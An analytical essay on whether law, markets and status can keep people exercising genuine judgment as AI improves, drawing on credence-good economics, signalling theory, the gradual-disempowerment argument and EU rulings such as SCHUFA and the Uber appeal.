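# Demand for human judgment: can law, markets and status keep people deciding once AI decides better?

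## Why people might stop deciding, and three forces that could prevent it

Demand for human judgment is the willingness of people and institutions to pay for, or insist on, a human decision when a machine could decide instead. It became a practical matter only with artificial intelligence (AI). By late 2026, AI agents carry out many professional tasks from start to finish, especially in programming, whereas earlier systems could only help.

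Anyone who works with an AI that is usually right has a reason to stop checking it, because the time spent checking looks wasted. If the habit of not checking spreads far enough, it ends in full deferral, in which people accept an AI's decisions without forming their own judgment. Nobody has to force or trick them into it, and each step may look sensible to the person who takes it. Competition adds to the pressure, because firms and workers who defer get more done than those who do not. Laws, buyers' tastes and admiration for skill might all encourage people to keep deciding for themselves.

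### The proposal to merge with AI

One answer, popular in Silicon Valley, is that people can keep up with the machines by joining them. The best-known statement of it is Sam Altman's *The Merge*, a 2017 essay by the head of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Altman thought the merge had already begun, since phones tell people what to do and social media feeds determine how they feel. It might continue through electrodes in the brain, or simply through everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. He called it "probably our best-case scenario". His reason was conflict: two species that both want to be dominant will fight, so it is better to be one team. Otherwise humanity would serve as "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main system.)

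Altman's public tone has since changed. In May 2026, he wrote that OpenAI wanted tools to "augment and elevate people" (The Nation, 2026). But he is still interested in the hardware. His brain-technology company, Merge Labs, has raised about $252 million, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s plan to put AI inside our minds* (Waite, 2026).

Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, gave a different reason. He argued in 2017 that people must connect their brains to technology or end up "effectively useless, or like a pet" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Inside the race to put computers in the human brain*). Neuralink's implant picks up signals from neurons and sends the data to a phone or tablet. The first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, is paralysed from the neck down. The implant lets him move a cursor by thinking about it, according to Vance's LIFE magazine story, *The Merge*.

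That is a long way from keeping pace with AI. Forlini counted about 26 Neuralink users in November 2026, all of them severely disabled, and no brain implant was yet on the US market. Later that month, Neuralink won regulatory approval to start a pivotal trial in patients with the nerve disease ALS, according to The News International's *Who will lead the Brain-Computer Interface race?* (2026). Companies run pivotal trials to support an application to sell a product.

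At TED 2026 in Vancouver, the entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix argued bluntly that competition will push people to merge with AI. "Someone you work with will get it first," he said, as quoted by the Center for Genetics and Society (2026). He predicted that the rest will hold out for a while, as they did with smartphones, and then give in because "the advantages of integration will be hard to compete with". The summary of his talk, *Why humans should merge with AI*, condenses his advice to "eat the AI".

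Phoenix may well be right about the holdouts, but whatever pressure leads the last of them to accept an implant will continue after the operation.

### The brain as the slow part

When a person merges with an AI, the biological share of the combined system's thinking is the part done by the human brain. Shulman (2023), in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, argued that research will keep improving the AI while brains stay much as they are, so that human-AI cyborgs become "basically AI systems". He thought the available enhancements would let people keep up with advanced AI for a few weeks or months at most. Musk faced a version of this objection as early as 2017. The Conversation's *Merging our brains with machines won’t stop the rise of the robots* granted that people might at first be useful in such a system, but argued that better technology leaves less reason to include them.

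As the AI part of a merged person gets faster, stopping to review its decisions puts that person at a greater relative disadvantage to rivals who skip the review. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the AI part reaches a decision in one second and the brain takes a minute to review it. The merged person needs 61 seconds, so a rival who skips the review is 61 times faster. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the merged person still needs 60.1 seconds, while the rival needs a tenth of a second and is about 600 times faster.

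Musk's answer is that fingers are too slow, and that a direct link to the brain would release its real speed. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, call this "the Musk illusion". They collected estimates of how much information people handle when they type, move, perceive or memorise, counting only information that changes the outcome of the task. One bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. English prose carries roughly one bit per character, so someone who types ten characters a second produces about ten bits a second. How hard the typist hits the keys doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text.

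The figure was about ten bits a second for very different activities. The senses take in about a billion bits a second, a hundred million times as much. Zheng and Meister therefore predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about ten bits a second with or without the implant, so he could use a telephone instead.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports an objection to the figure by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who accept the limit for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. This does not help Musk much, since weighing a decision is deliberate thought. Jiang (2026) gives a better reason for caution in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*. All the existing measurements come from people acting through ordinary bodies, so people could still form plans internally at a faster rate. How fast is an open empirical question.

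Jiang also identifies a delay that adding electrodes would not remove. A sensitive implant can pick up a word that the user considered and dropped, or a movement that the user prepared and then cancelled. The user has to select, recognise and authorise such a signal before it counts as their own expression. A designer can save time by cutting that step, but the system then acts on a forecast of what the user wants instead of on the user's decision. Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, described something close to this to Forlini when he spoke of an implant that detects what a hungry person wants to eat and perhaps orders it from a delivery app.

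Still, people can be useful even when they are slow. *Cyborg periods*, a post from the research group ACS, divides the history of a field into three stages. At first people clearly outperform AI, then a person and an AI together outperform either alone, and finally the human contribution is "negligible to negative". Chess and go have passed through all three, but *Cyborg periods* allows that some fields may never reach the last. In the middle stage, adding a person improves the result, so the objection applies only where speed or cost matters and the improvement is no longer large enough to justify the wait. Someone choosing a house, for example, can wait a minute. Shulman's point is a reason to expect such cases to become rarer, but it doesn't establish how quickly.

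### The same pressure on firms, states and cultures

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to whole societies, without needing implants. Economies, states and cultures currently serve human wants tolerably well. People steer them by voting and by choosing what to buy, but the paper argues that it matters more that none of these systems can run without people. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them productive, and one that relies on human soldiers has to worry that they may refuse an order.

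AI weakens that dependence. A firm that lets AI choose its investments and suppliers will eventually make better and faster decisions than a firm with strict human oversight, and the second firm must then do the same or fall behind. Workers and employers who see this coming stop investing in human training, so people become less skilled and the case for AI gets stronger. Governments face the same choice in defence and administration because they compete with rival states. In culture, AI cheaply produces songs and stories tailored to each listener, and people who avoid it gradually lose touch with what everyone else is talking about. These pressures don't require any AI to plot, and the paper concludes that "those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not."

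People may keep their titles even if they stop deciding. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who appear to make the decisions while AI systems advise them on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the current law is.

Kulveit and colleagues expect neither preferences nor rules to do much to slow this down. Consumers can boycott a company or buy in line with their values, but this power shrinks if AI takes over the work they earn their money from. Human artists survive, but increasingly in niche markets or as high-level directors of work that AI carries out. Governments could mandate human oversight of critical decisions, or tax AI revenue to subsidise human participation, and cultural norms could favour human agency. Kulveit and colleagues think such measures "will likely serve mostly as stopgaps". The more value a rule sacrifices, the greater the incentive to get round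 it, and a country that keeps its people in charge may fall behind others. Companies that grow rich on AI can also spend the money on changing the rules.

This argument about incentives is serious, but it has very little measurement behind it. It also reaches its stopgap verdict too quickly. That verdict is convincing if human decisions are purely a cost, which a firm bears only when forced to. But competition rewards whatever customers will pay for. If enough patients prefer a clinic where a doctor decides, a clinic that dismisses its doctors loses business even if no regulator intervenes. The verdict therefore depends heavily on how large such demand is and how well it would survive a fall in people's incomes, and Kulveit and colleagues estimate neither.

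### Law, buyers and status

Legal accountability means that an identifiable person must answer for a decision. It often requires human sign-off, which means a named person must approve the decision before it takes effect. For example, a pharmacist will not hand over strong painkillers until a licensed prescriber has signed for them, no matter how good the software that calculated the dose is.

Another force is the human-made premium, the extra amount buyers pay for something because a person made or did it. A shopper at a craft fair may pay several times as much for a hand-thrown mug as for a supermarket mug that holds coffee just as well.

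Status could also keep people deciding, because people admire skill exercised without help from AI. Pub quizzes ban phones, for example, and nobody would admire a team that used one, because anyone with a phone could win.

The worries in *Gradual Disempowerment* apply unequally to these three forces. Required sign-off is the easiest to evade, because the firm that must obtain the signature usually gains nothing from the thought behind it. The premium for human judgment depends on buyers who have money. Status requires few resources and can survive a great deal of automation (people still play chess), but people seem unlikely to admire someone for processing mortgage applications unaided.

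In all three cases, people can also fake the human involvement. A prescriber can sign without looking, a factory mug can carry a handmade label, and a quiz team can hide an earpiece. The temptation is greater where nobody can check.

### A test for real judgment

From here on, "genuine human judgment" means that a person weighs the case and that the outcome would have been different if they had judged it differently. Human involvement is "nominal" when a person is present, named or signing, but their thinking does not affect the outcome. The test is counterfactual, meaning it depends on something that did not happen.

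Suppose a health insurer's AI recommends refusing a claim for a back operation, and a doctor must approve the refusal. One doctor reads the file, sees that the patient has not yet tried physiotherapy, and approves the refusal. Another approves it without reading the file. The patient would get the same letter from either, but only the first doctor formed a view of the claim. If the file had shown six months of failed physiotherapy, the first doctor would have judged the operation justified and the insurer would have paid, while the second would still have approved the refusal.

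His click was needed for the refusal to take effect, just as ink is needed for a rubber stamp to work, but the test concerns judgment, and he made none.

Reading the file is not enough either if the doctor's objection cannot change the outcome. Suppose she studies the file, disagrees with the AI, and enters an objection in a queue nobody opens. Her involvement is nominal because the outcome would have been the same whatever she thought. A doctor who reads only the AI's summary is harder to classify. She forms a judgment and can overturn the refusal, but she cannot act on a fact that the summary omits, so she judges only part of the case. Legislators and courts, which have their own definitions of meaningful involvement, have to decide how much of a case a person must judge for her involvement to count.

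Agreement with the machine is also weak evidence of careful review, because careful and careless reviewers alike will approve nearly everything an accurate system produces. To tell them apart, someone has to count how many of the system's errors each reviewer caught.

### Employed, answerable, deciding

The doctor who clicks "approve" on a refusal draws a salary and may have to explain the refusal to a court or a medical board, but he does not make the decision. In arguments about AI and work, people often assume that securing employment, accountability or decision-making secures the other two.

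Deciding, having a job and answering for the outcome do not always go together, even without AI. Jurors decide whether a defendant is guilty, but the court does not employ them and they do not normally have to answer for the verdict. A dog's owner may have to answer for a bite they never decided on. A courier who follows a dispatcher's route has a job, but does not choose the route and is not to blame if it is a bad one.

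A count of jobs is therefore poor evidence of who decides. Employment figures would not change if an insurer kept all its doctors but their approvals became mere clicks. Kulveit and colleagues allow for this by proposing to track not only labour's share of the economy but also the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make. Liability rules have a similar limit, since they can guarantee that someone is to blame without guaranteeing that this person thought about the case. The merged worker whom Phoenix describes could pass both checks with a biological share close to zero, because she would still have her job, her licence and her name on the file.

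## Theory: when demand for human judgment produces it and when it produces imitation

Phoenix's merged worker keeps her licence because nobody else can tell which part of her did the thinking. Economists have studied a milder version of this problem for half a century, mostly using the examples of doctors and car mechanics. Their models help explain when a customer who pays for human judgment will get it, though they don't show how many people want it.

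### A service nobody can inspect

Shoppers can judge a shirt by inspecting it before they buy it, and a wine by drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the credence good, whose quality buyers can't check even after using it. Car repair is the standard example, since a driver whose car runs again still doesn't know whether it needed the new part. Economists also use the term for goods such as organic food and dolphin-friendly tuna, where buyers know what they want but can't tell whether they got it (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter 2011, *The Economics of Credence Goods*).

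Human judgment is usually the same kind of credence good as the tuna. A patient who pays for a radiologist to read her scan knows what she wants, but the report looks the same whether the radiologist studied the scan or signed what the software wrote.

In their survey *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) worked out which kind of fraud is profitable. Suppose a garage's customers check only that the car works. A dishonest garage then does the cheap repair and bills for the expensive one. It has no reason to do an expensive repair that the car doesn't need, because that would raise its costs without raising the bill. In a clinic, the software's reading corresponds to the cheap repair and the radiologist's to the expensive one. If patients check only whether the diagnosis is right, the clinic makes the most money by running the software and charging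 for the radiologist. As long as the software is accurate, these patients have no reason to complain.

Drivers sometimes ask a mechanic to leave the replaced part in the boot as evidence that the work was done. Written reasons used to provide similar evidence that a decision-maker had read the file, because it was hard to write a convincing page about it otherwise. A language model can now write that page in seconds, so written reasons no longer provide that evidence.

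Liability looks like the obvious alternative and has good experimental support. Dulleck and colleagues had 936 people play buyers and sellers under sixteen combinations of rules and market conditions. Under the liability rule, a seller had to solve the buyer's problem. Under the verifiability rule, a seller could charge only for the service she had provided. In theory, either rule should have made the market efficient, but in the experiment liability made a large difference and verifiability made very little.

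However, liability of this kind guarantees only a result, so a seller who delivers it can still bill for work she did not do. It protects a patient who wants a correct diagnosis, but not one who wants a doctor to have thought about her.

In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) ran similar markets in which the human experts could hand their decisions to a language model, and most did. These markets worked better than markets with only human experts when customers could see what goal an expert had given the model, but not when experts could hide it.

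That is a good argument for disclosure, but disclosure did not keep the experts deciding. Experts who delegated and openly told the model to look after customers took business from those who decided for themselves. Honest disclosure helps human judgment only where buyers want a human to decide, and the customers in this game had little reason to care, because they earned money only from having their problem solved.

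### How fakes drive out the real thing

Faking also hurts suppliers who don't fake. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"* (American slang for bad cars), explained why through the market for used cars, where sellers know more than buyers about the cars. In his example, the quality of the cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Each car is worth its quality to its owner and 1.5 times that to a buyer, so every car ought to be sold.

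But at a price of 1, only owners whose cars are worth 1 or less will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody will pay 1. If the price falls, the owners of the better remaining cars withdraw them, and the average car is again worth less to buyers than the price. This happens at every price, so trade stops.

Suppose, with invented figures, that clinics sell second opinions. Patients would pay $250 for an opinion from a doctor who had read the file and $50 for one that software wrote, but they cannot tell which they are getting. An honest opinion costs the clinic $200. If four clinics in ten fake it, the average opinion is worth $170 to a patient, so an honest clinic loses $30 on each. If that clinic closes or starts faking too, the average falls further. With these figures, honest clinics cannot cover their costs once more than a quarter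 of clinics fake.

In Akerlof's used-car market, owners learn a car's quality after driving it for a while, but a patient may never find out whether a doctor read her file, so a clinic's past patients cannot warn new ones.

### What keeps a supplier honest

Whether an individual clinic fakes a review depends on how much it saves by faking, how much it could lose and how likely it is to be caught. Let r be the revenue per case that depends on the doctor's signature. A genuine review costs c_H and a nominal one costs c_N. If someone discovers that a review was nominal, which happens with probability q, the clinic loses r and pays a penalty F.

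A clinic that does the genuine review earns r − c_H. A clinic that fakes it always pays c_N. It keeps r if nobody notices, and otherwise loses r and pays F as well, so on average it earns r − c_N − q(r + F). The honest clinic does at least as well if

q(r + F) ≥ c_H − c_N.

The left side is the expected loss from faking, and the right side is the saving. The clinic must also at least break even on honest work, so r ≥ c_H.

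Suppose, for illustration, that a clinic earns $250 for each case, the penalty for faking a review is $80, a doctor's time costs $200 an hour and a click of approval costs 20 cents. A genuine six-minute review costs $20, so faking it saves $19.80. A clinic caught faking loses the fee and pays the penalty, a total of $330, so a detection rate of 6% is enough to deter it. If the case needs a full hour, faking saves $199.80, and the detection rate has to be about 61%.

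It is therefore fairly easy to get someone to take a quick look at a case, but hard to get them to think about it for long. A doctor who spends six minutes on a case that needs an hour is harder to catch than one who never opens the file, because she can answer simple questions about it.

A clinic that has no doctor to do the work, however, earns nothing unless it fakes that work. Staying out of the market means giving up $249.80, so deterring the clinic takes a detection rate of about 76%. In *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, McGurk and Khachaturov (2026) give a closely related condition for this kind of fraud. A label saying a person made something is believable if a false claim costs an AI producer more than the premium it would bring, and if proving a true claim costs a human producer less than the premium. They expect the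 premium to rise as AI output floods the market, while better imitation makes false claims cheaper.

A large premium for human judgment may, however, keep established suppliers honest while attracting complete frauds. If revenue rises from $250 to $1,000, a detection rate of only about 2% is enough to deter the clinic with the six-minute doctor from cheating, because it has more to lose. Deterring the clinic without a doctor now takes a rate of about 93%.

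The hardest term to raise is q, because patients and regulators often discover careless review only when a decision goes wrong. Suppose the AI is wrong in 10% of cases and 70% of its errors lead to an investigation that exposes the missing review. Then q is 7%, just enough to make the six-minute review worthwhile. If the AI improves until it is wrong in only 1% of cases, q falls to 0.7%, and faking the review becomes better for the reviewer. Better AI therefore makes it safer to fake review, even if the law, the fee and the penalty stay the same. An auditor can avoid this problem by planting false recommendations and counting how many the reviewer catches, because planted errors do not become rarer as the AI improves.

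A harsh penalty can make up for a low q. If a faker risked losing a licence worth $200,000, a detection rate of about 0.1% would be enough to deter faking even the hour-long review. But authorities may hesitate to revoke a licence over an unread file if the decision was correct, and a threat that nobody expects them to carry out adds little to F.

All this assumes that the supplier cares only about money. Erlei notes that markets for expert services often work better than such models predict, partly because experts are more honest than the models assume. Plenty of doctors would read the file even if q were zero. They would still have higher costs than rivals who don't read it, so the condition matters most over time, as it affects which clinics grow.

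### Displays that are hard to fake

An honest supplier could try to prove its honesty instead of waiting for an inspector. Any such proof has to be a costly signal, which people believe because it is hard to produce without the quality it is meant to show. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed that the signal must be harder to produce for people who lack the quality than for people who have it, so a signal that is equally hard for everyone does not work.

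In his example, less productive workers produce 1 and more productive workers produce 2, and employers cannot tell them apart. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker would keep only 0.5 after spending 1.5 on education, so he skips it and earns 1. A more productive worker spends only 0.75 and keeps 1.25, so she studies. Any threshold between 1 and 2 separates the two groups in the same way. The employers are then right to believe that educated workers are more productive, even though education in this example teaches nothing useful.

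Written reasons no longer meet Spence's requirement, because a doctor who has not read the file can now produce them as easily as one who has. Questioning the doctor in person, without notice or a screen, would still meet it, because only someone who knew the case could answer easily. It would take more of the doctor's time, which somebody would have to pay for.

Admiration for such displays might keep human thinking in use indefinitely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a version of this hope in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), where he imagined a distant future in which competition favours minds that give up play, art and perhaps even consciousness. Many seemingly useless things that people and animals do may be signals that are hard to fake. A peacock's tail, for example, is a burden that only a fit bird can carry. Humour and poetry might survive for the same reason, as evidence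 of a good mind.

Bostrom doubted that extravagant displays would persist. Many natural displays serve to attract mates, which might not matter to minds that reproduce by copying themselves. Some displays also have no value in themselves, such as a chief destroying his own wealth to outdo a rival. His most relevant objection is that if auditors could inspect a mind directly and certify what it can do, a truthful signal would take far fewer resources to send, and nobody would need the extravagant display. Professional lenders already prefer bank statements to designer suits and Rolex watches.

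This objection is convincing for skills that people value as evidence of something else. An employer who is impressed by a chess title because it suggests intelligence will lose interest in chess once a reliable intelligence test is available. A chess fan will stay interested because she wants to see a person play well, which an auditor can confirm but not replace. Better auditing therefore helps human skill where people admire the skill itself and harms it where they use it to infer something else. It also raises q, which Bostrom leaves out because he was not concerned with fake human involvement.

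### Wanting good results and wanting a person

Customers for human judgment differ in the same way as the chess fan and the employer. Some want human judgment because it improves the result, which is instrumental demand, while others want it for its own sake, even if the result is no better, which is intrinsic demand. The revenue r can come from either kind of demand, but the two respond very differently to better AI.

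Take a system that decides insurance claims, and suppose that a wrong decision costs $1,000 on average. A human reviewer catches 60% of its errors, but she also makes some of her own and wrongly overturns 1% of its correct decisions. If the system is wrong in 5% of cases, her work prevents $30 of harm per case and causes $9.50. The gain is $20.50, which just covers a $20 review. If the error rate falls to 1%, she prevents $6 of harm and causes $9.90. The insurer would then get worse decisions with her than without her, even if she worked for nothing. (These figures too are invented.)

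Instrumental demand can outlast a fall in the error rate if the remaining errors are serious enough. If one decision in a thousand would cost a million dollars and the reviewer caught 60% of those, her work would be worth nearly $600 a case. That would justify human review of decisions such as shutting down a power station long after it had stopped making sense for dental claims. This assumes that she stays alert even though she almost never sees an error.

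None of these calculations applies to intrinsic demand. Someone who wants a person to lead her mother's funeral is not comparing error rates, so a better machine gives her no reason to change her mind.

The invention of photography separated the two kinds of demand. In the essay *Someday we will all be artists*, Alex Imas of the University of Chicago's business school describes how many portrait painters lost their livelihoods because clients who wanted a likeness could get a cheaper one from a camera. Painting itself flourished, and artists turned to what a camera could not do. Imas thinks buyers of art enter into a relationship with the artist. After hearing one track by the band Geese, for example, he began obsessively reading about its members. An AI might someday produce an equally good album, but he would have nobody to read about.

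From this he argues that as AI makes ordinary goods cheaper, people will have more money and free time, and will spend more on things whose value depends on who made them, such as live performance and artisanal furniture. Human work will shift to the goods and services that buyers want a person to provide, and eventually most people may do something that would count as art or craft today. He points out that six in ten of today's jobs did not exist in 1940.

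The argument requires spending on human work to rise faster than income, because otherwise that work won't become a larger part of the economy. If a household's income doubles from $50,000 to $100,000 and its spending on human-made goods rises from $1,000 to $1,500, it spends more on them, but their share of its income falls from 2% to 1.5%. Spending on concerts might plausibly rise faster than income, but spending on human accountants is much less likely to. The figure about 1940 shows that new kinds of work appear, but it doesn't show that buyers will want people to do future kinds.

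It also matters whose income rises. McGurk and Khachaturov expect a premium for human work too, but they think AI may shift income from workers to the owners of AI systems. The buyers would then mostly be rich people and institutions that need an accountable human. They admit that the most obvious historical precedent is discouraging, since factories generally drove down the earnings of hand workers and did not turn them into prized artisans. They believe this time may differ because AI also competes in markets where the maker's identity is part of the product, but they warn that the market could pay very well yet support few people.

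Imas's argument is also about more than judgment. He admires an artist who uses AI as one of his materials, and he values the artist's story and choices. A fan might stay attached to a singer even if AI wrote many of the songs, as long as the singer still showed up and sang them.

### Which part of the work the buyer wants

McGurk and Khachaturov offer a way of sorting these cases. They distinguish three kinds of labour whose value depends on a person's presence.

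A therapist or tutor does relational presence labour, in which the client pays for another person's attention. Verifying it would require evidence that a person took part in a meaningful way. A potter does aesthetic provenance labour. Buyers value the pot for its origin and the traces of effort in it, so they need a credible account of where it came from. Even a little AI involvement may make such work less appealing. McGurk and Khachaturov cite an auction experiment by Mandel and Imas in which it sharply lowered what people would pay for art. A lawyer or doctor does accountability labour, and clients pay partly because she will answer for mistakes. Here one would have to verify who bears the legal or professional risk. McGurk and Khachaturov call the main danger "liability laundering", which presumably means using a person's name to absorb the blame for a machine's decision.

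Under the test of "constitutive human presence", human work keeps its premium if a particular person's judgment, attention, accountability, authorship or participation is part of what the buyer is paying for, and loses it if the person is incidental to the purchase. The test does not depend on whether a machine took part, because most work of any kind will soon involve some AI.

This test is more useful than a strict division between human and machine. A novelist who uses AI to check her spelling passes, and so does a therapist whose software writes up the notes. But the test depends on what the buyer values, whereas the test for genuine human judgment depends on what affects the outcome, so the two can give different answers. Suppose a company hires an engineer to certify a bridge design because its insurer wants someone to sue. The company is paying for her accountability, so by the first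 test her presence is constitutive even if she never opens the drawings, though by the second her involvement would then be nominal.

Of the five things on McGurk and Khachaturov's list, accountability is probably the easiest to prove, since a contract or a public register can establish it. Judgment and attention leave much weaker evidence. A supplier that has to document a human role will naturally choose the part that is easy to document.

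### A signature can outlive the decision

Some institutions keep a human decision-maker for centuries after the role has stopped involving any real decision. A bill that passes both houses of the British Parliament still becomes law only when the monarch gives royal assent, but no monarch has refused since Queen Anne in 1708. Nobody expects the text of a bill to depend on what the monarch thinks of it, so the monarch's involvement is nominal by the test for genuine judgment.

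The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave a general explanation for such survivals in 1977. Organisations adopt formal structures partly because outsiders consider those structures proper, which brings the organisation support and money. If a structure gets in the way of the work, the organisation keeps it for show, does the work separately, and avoids inspecting too closely how the two relate.

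Royal assent is a good example of imitated judgment. It takes almost no effort, gives new laws a familiar and dignified origin, and would be more trouble to abolish than to keep. It also goes further than ordinary faking, because people have come to want the monarch's involvement to be nominal. A monarch who read a bill, judged it unwise and refused to sign would start a constitutional crisis. A doctor who reviews an accurate system's recommendations could face similar pressure. Nobody asks why she approved a recommendation, but if she overrules one, she may have to explain herself to a manager, and she will look reckless if she turns out to be wrong.

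In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, asked how kings who once had absolute power became figureheads with "very little room to manoeuvre". He expects the same to happen to politicians, though he allows that voters may feel better represented at first.

Royal assent does far less harm than a signature that patients mistake for a sign of human judgment. When the monarch stopped judging bills, people whom voters can remove took over, and nobody is deceived about this. But royal assent does show that a legal requirement for a human signature can last three hundred years without preserving any judgment by the person who signs.

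### What each force checks

Law, buyers and status test for different things, which makes it harder for them to make up for one another's weaknesses. A court that enforces a sign-off rule looks mainly for someone who can be held responsible. Buyers who pay more for human-made products ask who made them. Contest organisers check that competitors had no help. Each test gives some evidence of human thinking, but a supplier can pass the first two without much of it.

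The gap is easy to see in a person merged with an AI. Suppose an architect has an implant whose AI part designs her buildings, while her brain mostly goes along with the result. She satisfies the law because she has a licence and a name, and a client whose roof collapses can sue her. She can often satisfy buyers too. Her website says that a human architect designs every house, and an inspector who visits her studio finds a woman with a pencil and no computer. A customer who wanted human ideas might feel cheated on learning about the implant, but the usual evidence of origin would not reveal it. Only a drawing contest that bans implants and scans for them would exclude her.

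Full deferral depends on whether the architect's brain weighs the design and could change it, and in this case it does not. She might object that the implant is part of her, so its judgment is her judgment. That is a serious philosophical position, and someone who holds it may conclude that no human judgment has been lost. But the same reasoning makes it hard to fault a doctor who clicks "approve" on whatever her computer recommends, because the two cases differ only in where the computer is.

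Bostrom described the extreme case of this development in a scenario called the Mindless Outsourcers. Minds that run as software buy in arithmetic, then language, and finally hire "executive-modules" to make their personal decisions. Those who prefer to keep their own abilities, like people who knit their own cardigans, are gradually outcompeted by more efficient rivals. The modules are certified, so certification alone does not prevent this outcome. It can show how well a module decides without requiring anyone else to think.

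Bostrom preferred to change the incentives by taxing such outsourcing and subsidising minds that keep the abilities worth having. For a merged person, that would require measuring the biological brain's share of the thinking. An implant might make this possible, since a device can record when it produced a suggestion and whether the brain altered it. Such a log would show more about the origin of a decision than anyone can learn today about an ordinary doctor's, but it would also be a record of someone's thoughts. McGurk and Khachaturov already object to continuously monitoring ordinary workers to prove human presence, and they propose limited statements about a person's role instead. With an implant, the statement would have to cover what happened inside the person's head, and it would be only as trustworthy as whoever issued it.

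Regulators could also borrow the contest organiser's method and regularly test professionals with their AI switched off. This would show that the architect can still design a house, but not that she uses that skill at work, when a client is waiting and the implant has already finished the drawings.

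## Statutes and court rulings that require a human decision

In 1978, France forbade its courts to base a judgment of anyone's behaviour on an automated profile. Officials and companies could use such profiles as long as the profile was not the only basis for the decision. European law still mostly follows this milder rule, so its effect depends heavily on what a person has to do before a decision no longer counts as purely automated.

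### What Article 22 forbids

The main rule today is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which took effect in 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. The regulation's examples are automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

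A company may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. The company can therefore comply by having a human decide at the start or, where an exception applies, by providing one afterwards to people who ask.

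Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, a company cannot escape Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement. For the involvement to count, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

A human overseer must have authority, so a doctor whose objections go into a queue that nobody opens doesn't qualify. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions use personal data, describes a real example. In 2020, England's exams regulator used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

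But the careless doctor who approves refusals without opening the file has authority and competence and doesn't use them. The guidelines try to cover him too, by treating a decision as solely automated if someone routinely applies machine-made profiles without any actual influence on the result. That comes close to the counterfactual test for genuine human judgment, but courts then have the awkward job of finding out whether a reviewer had any influence.

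### When a score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will pay their debts, and supplies them to lenders. One lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court papers call OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked what the agency held on her, it gave her her score and a broad outline of its method, but kept the details secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

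SCHUFA knew how it had calculated OQ's score but claimed it made no decision, while the lender made the decision but didn't know how the score worked. If the court had accepted SCHUFA's claim, nobody would have owed OQ an explanation.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), rejected the arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused consumers whose scores were too low. The CJEU reasoned that if the score counted only as a preparatory step, companies could get round Article 22 by dividing the work between them. It also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a company can breach it even if nobody invokes the right.

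The ruling is clever because a court can apply it by counting how often banks depart from the score, without having to establish what a loan officer was thinking. But as Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out, the CJEU relied on the German court's description of what banks do, so the result could differ for a score that lenders treat as one factor among several.

Counting how often people depart from a score can also mislead, because a careful loan officer may refuse nearly everyone with a terrible score, just as a careful reviewer approves nearly everything an accurate system produces. The SCHUFA test could therefore classify some real human judgment as automation. This mistake is better for the borrower than the opposite one, since it gives her more rights, but it means that employing loan officers is not enough for a bank to prove that they exercise judgment.

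### Uber's risk team

Uber drivers raised a different problem in the Dutch courts, because Uber said it did have human reviewers. The company had permanently closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber said that software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules. Uber said two members of its operational risk team then made the final decision, under internal protocols that required them to consider other facts as well as the software's output.

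This procedure is good on paper, and the court of first instance accepted it in 2021. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding in April 2023, as the barristers' chambers Fountain Court reported. The appeal court held that Uber had not shown its Kraków team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act", as translated in WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The judges had no examples or figures for cases in which the team blocked an account, spoke to the driver and then decided, so they treated three of the four closures as solely automated.

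The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account. The court thought the interview made real human intervention plausible enough.

An interview is decent evidence, since it takes a person's time and gives the driver a chance to say something the software doesn't know. But it doesn't prove that the interviewer was willing to change the outcome, because someone who had already decided to close the account could hold the same conversation. Under the counterfactual test, the court would also have needed to know how often the team reinstated drivers after an interview.

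The court helped the drivers most by expecting Uber to produce the evidence. A driver in Paris or London cannot know how staff in Kraków handled his file. In the earlier model, putting the burden on the company raises the probability of detection, q, for any case that reaches a court. Few cases do, because a driver first has to suspect that nobody read his file.

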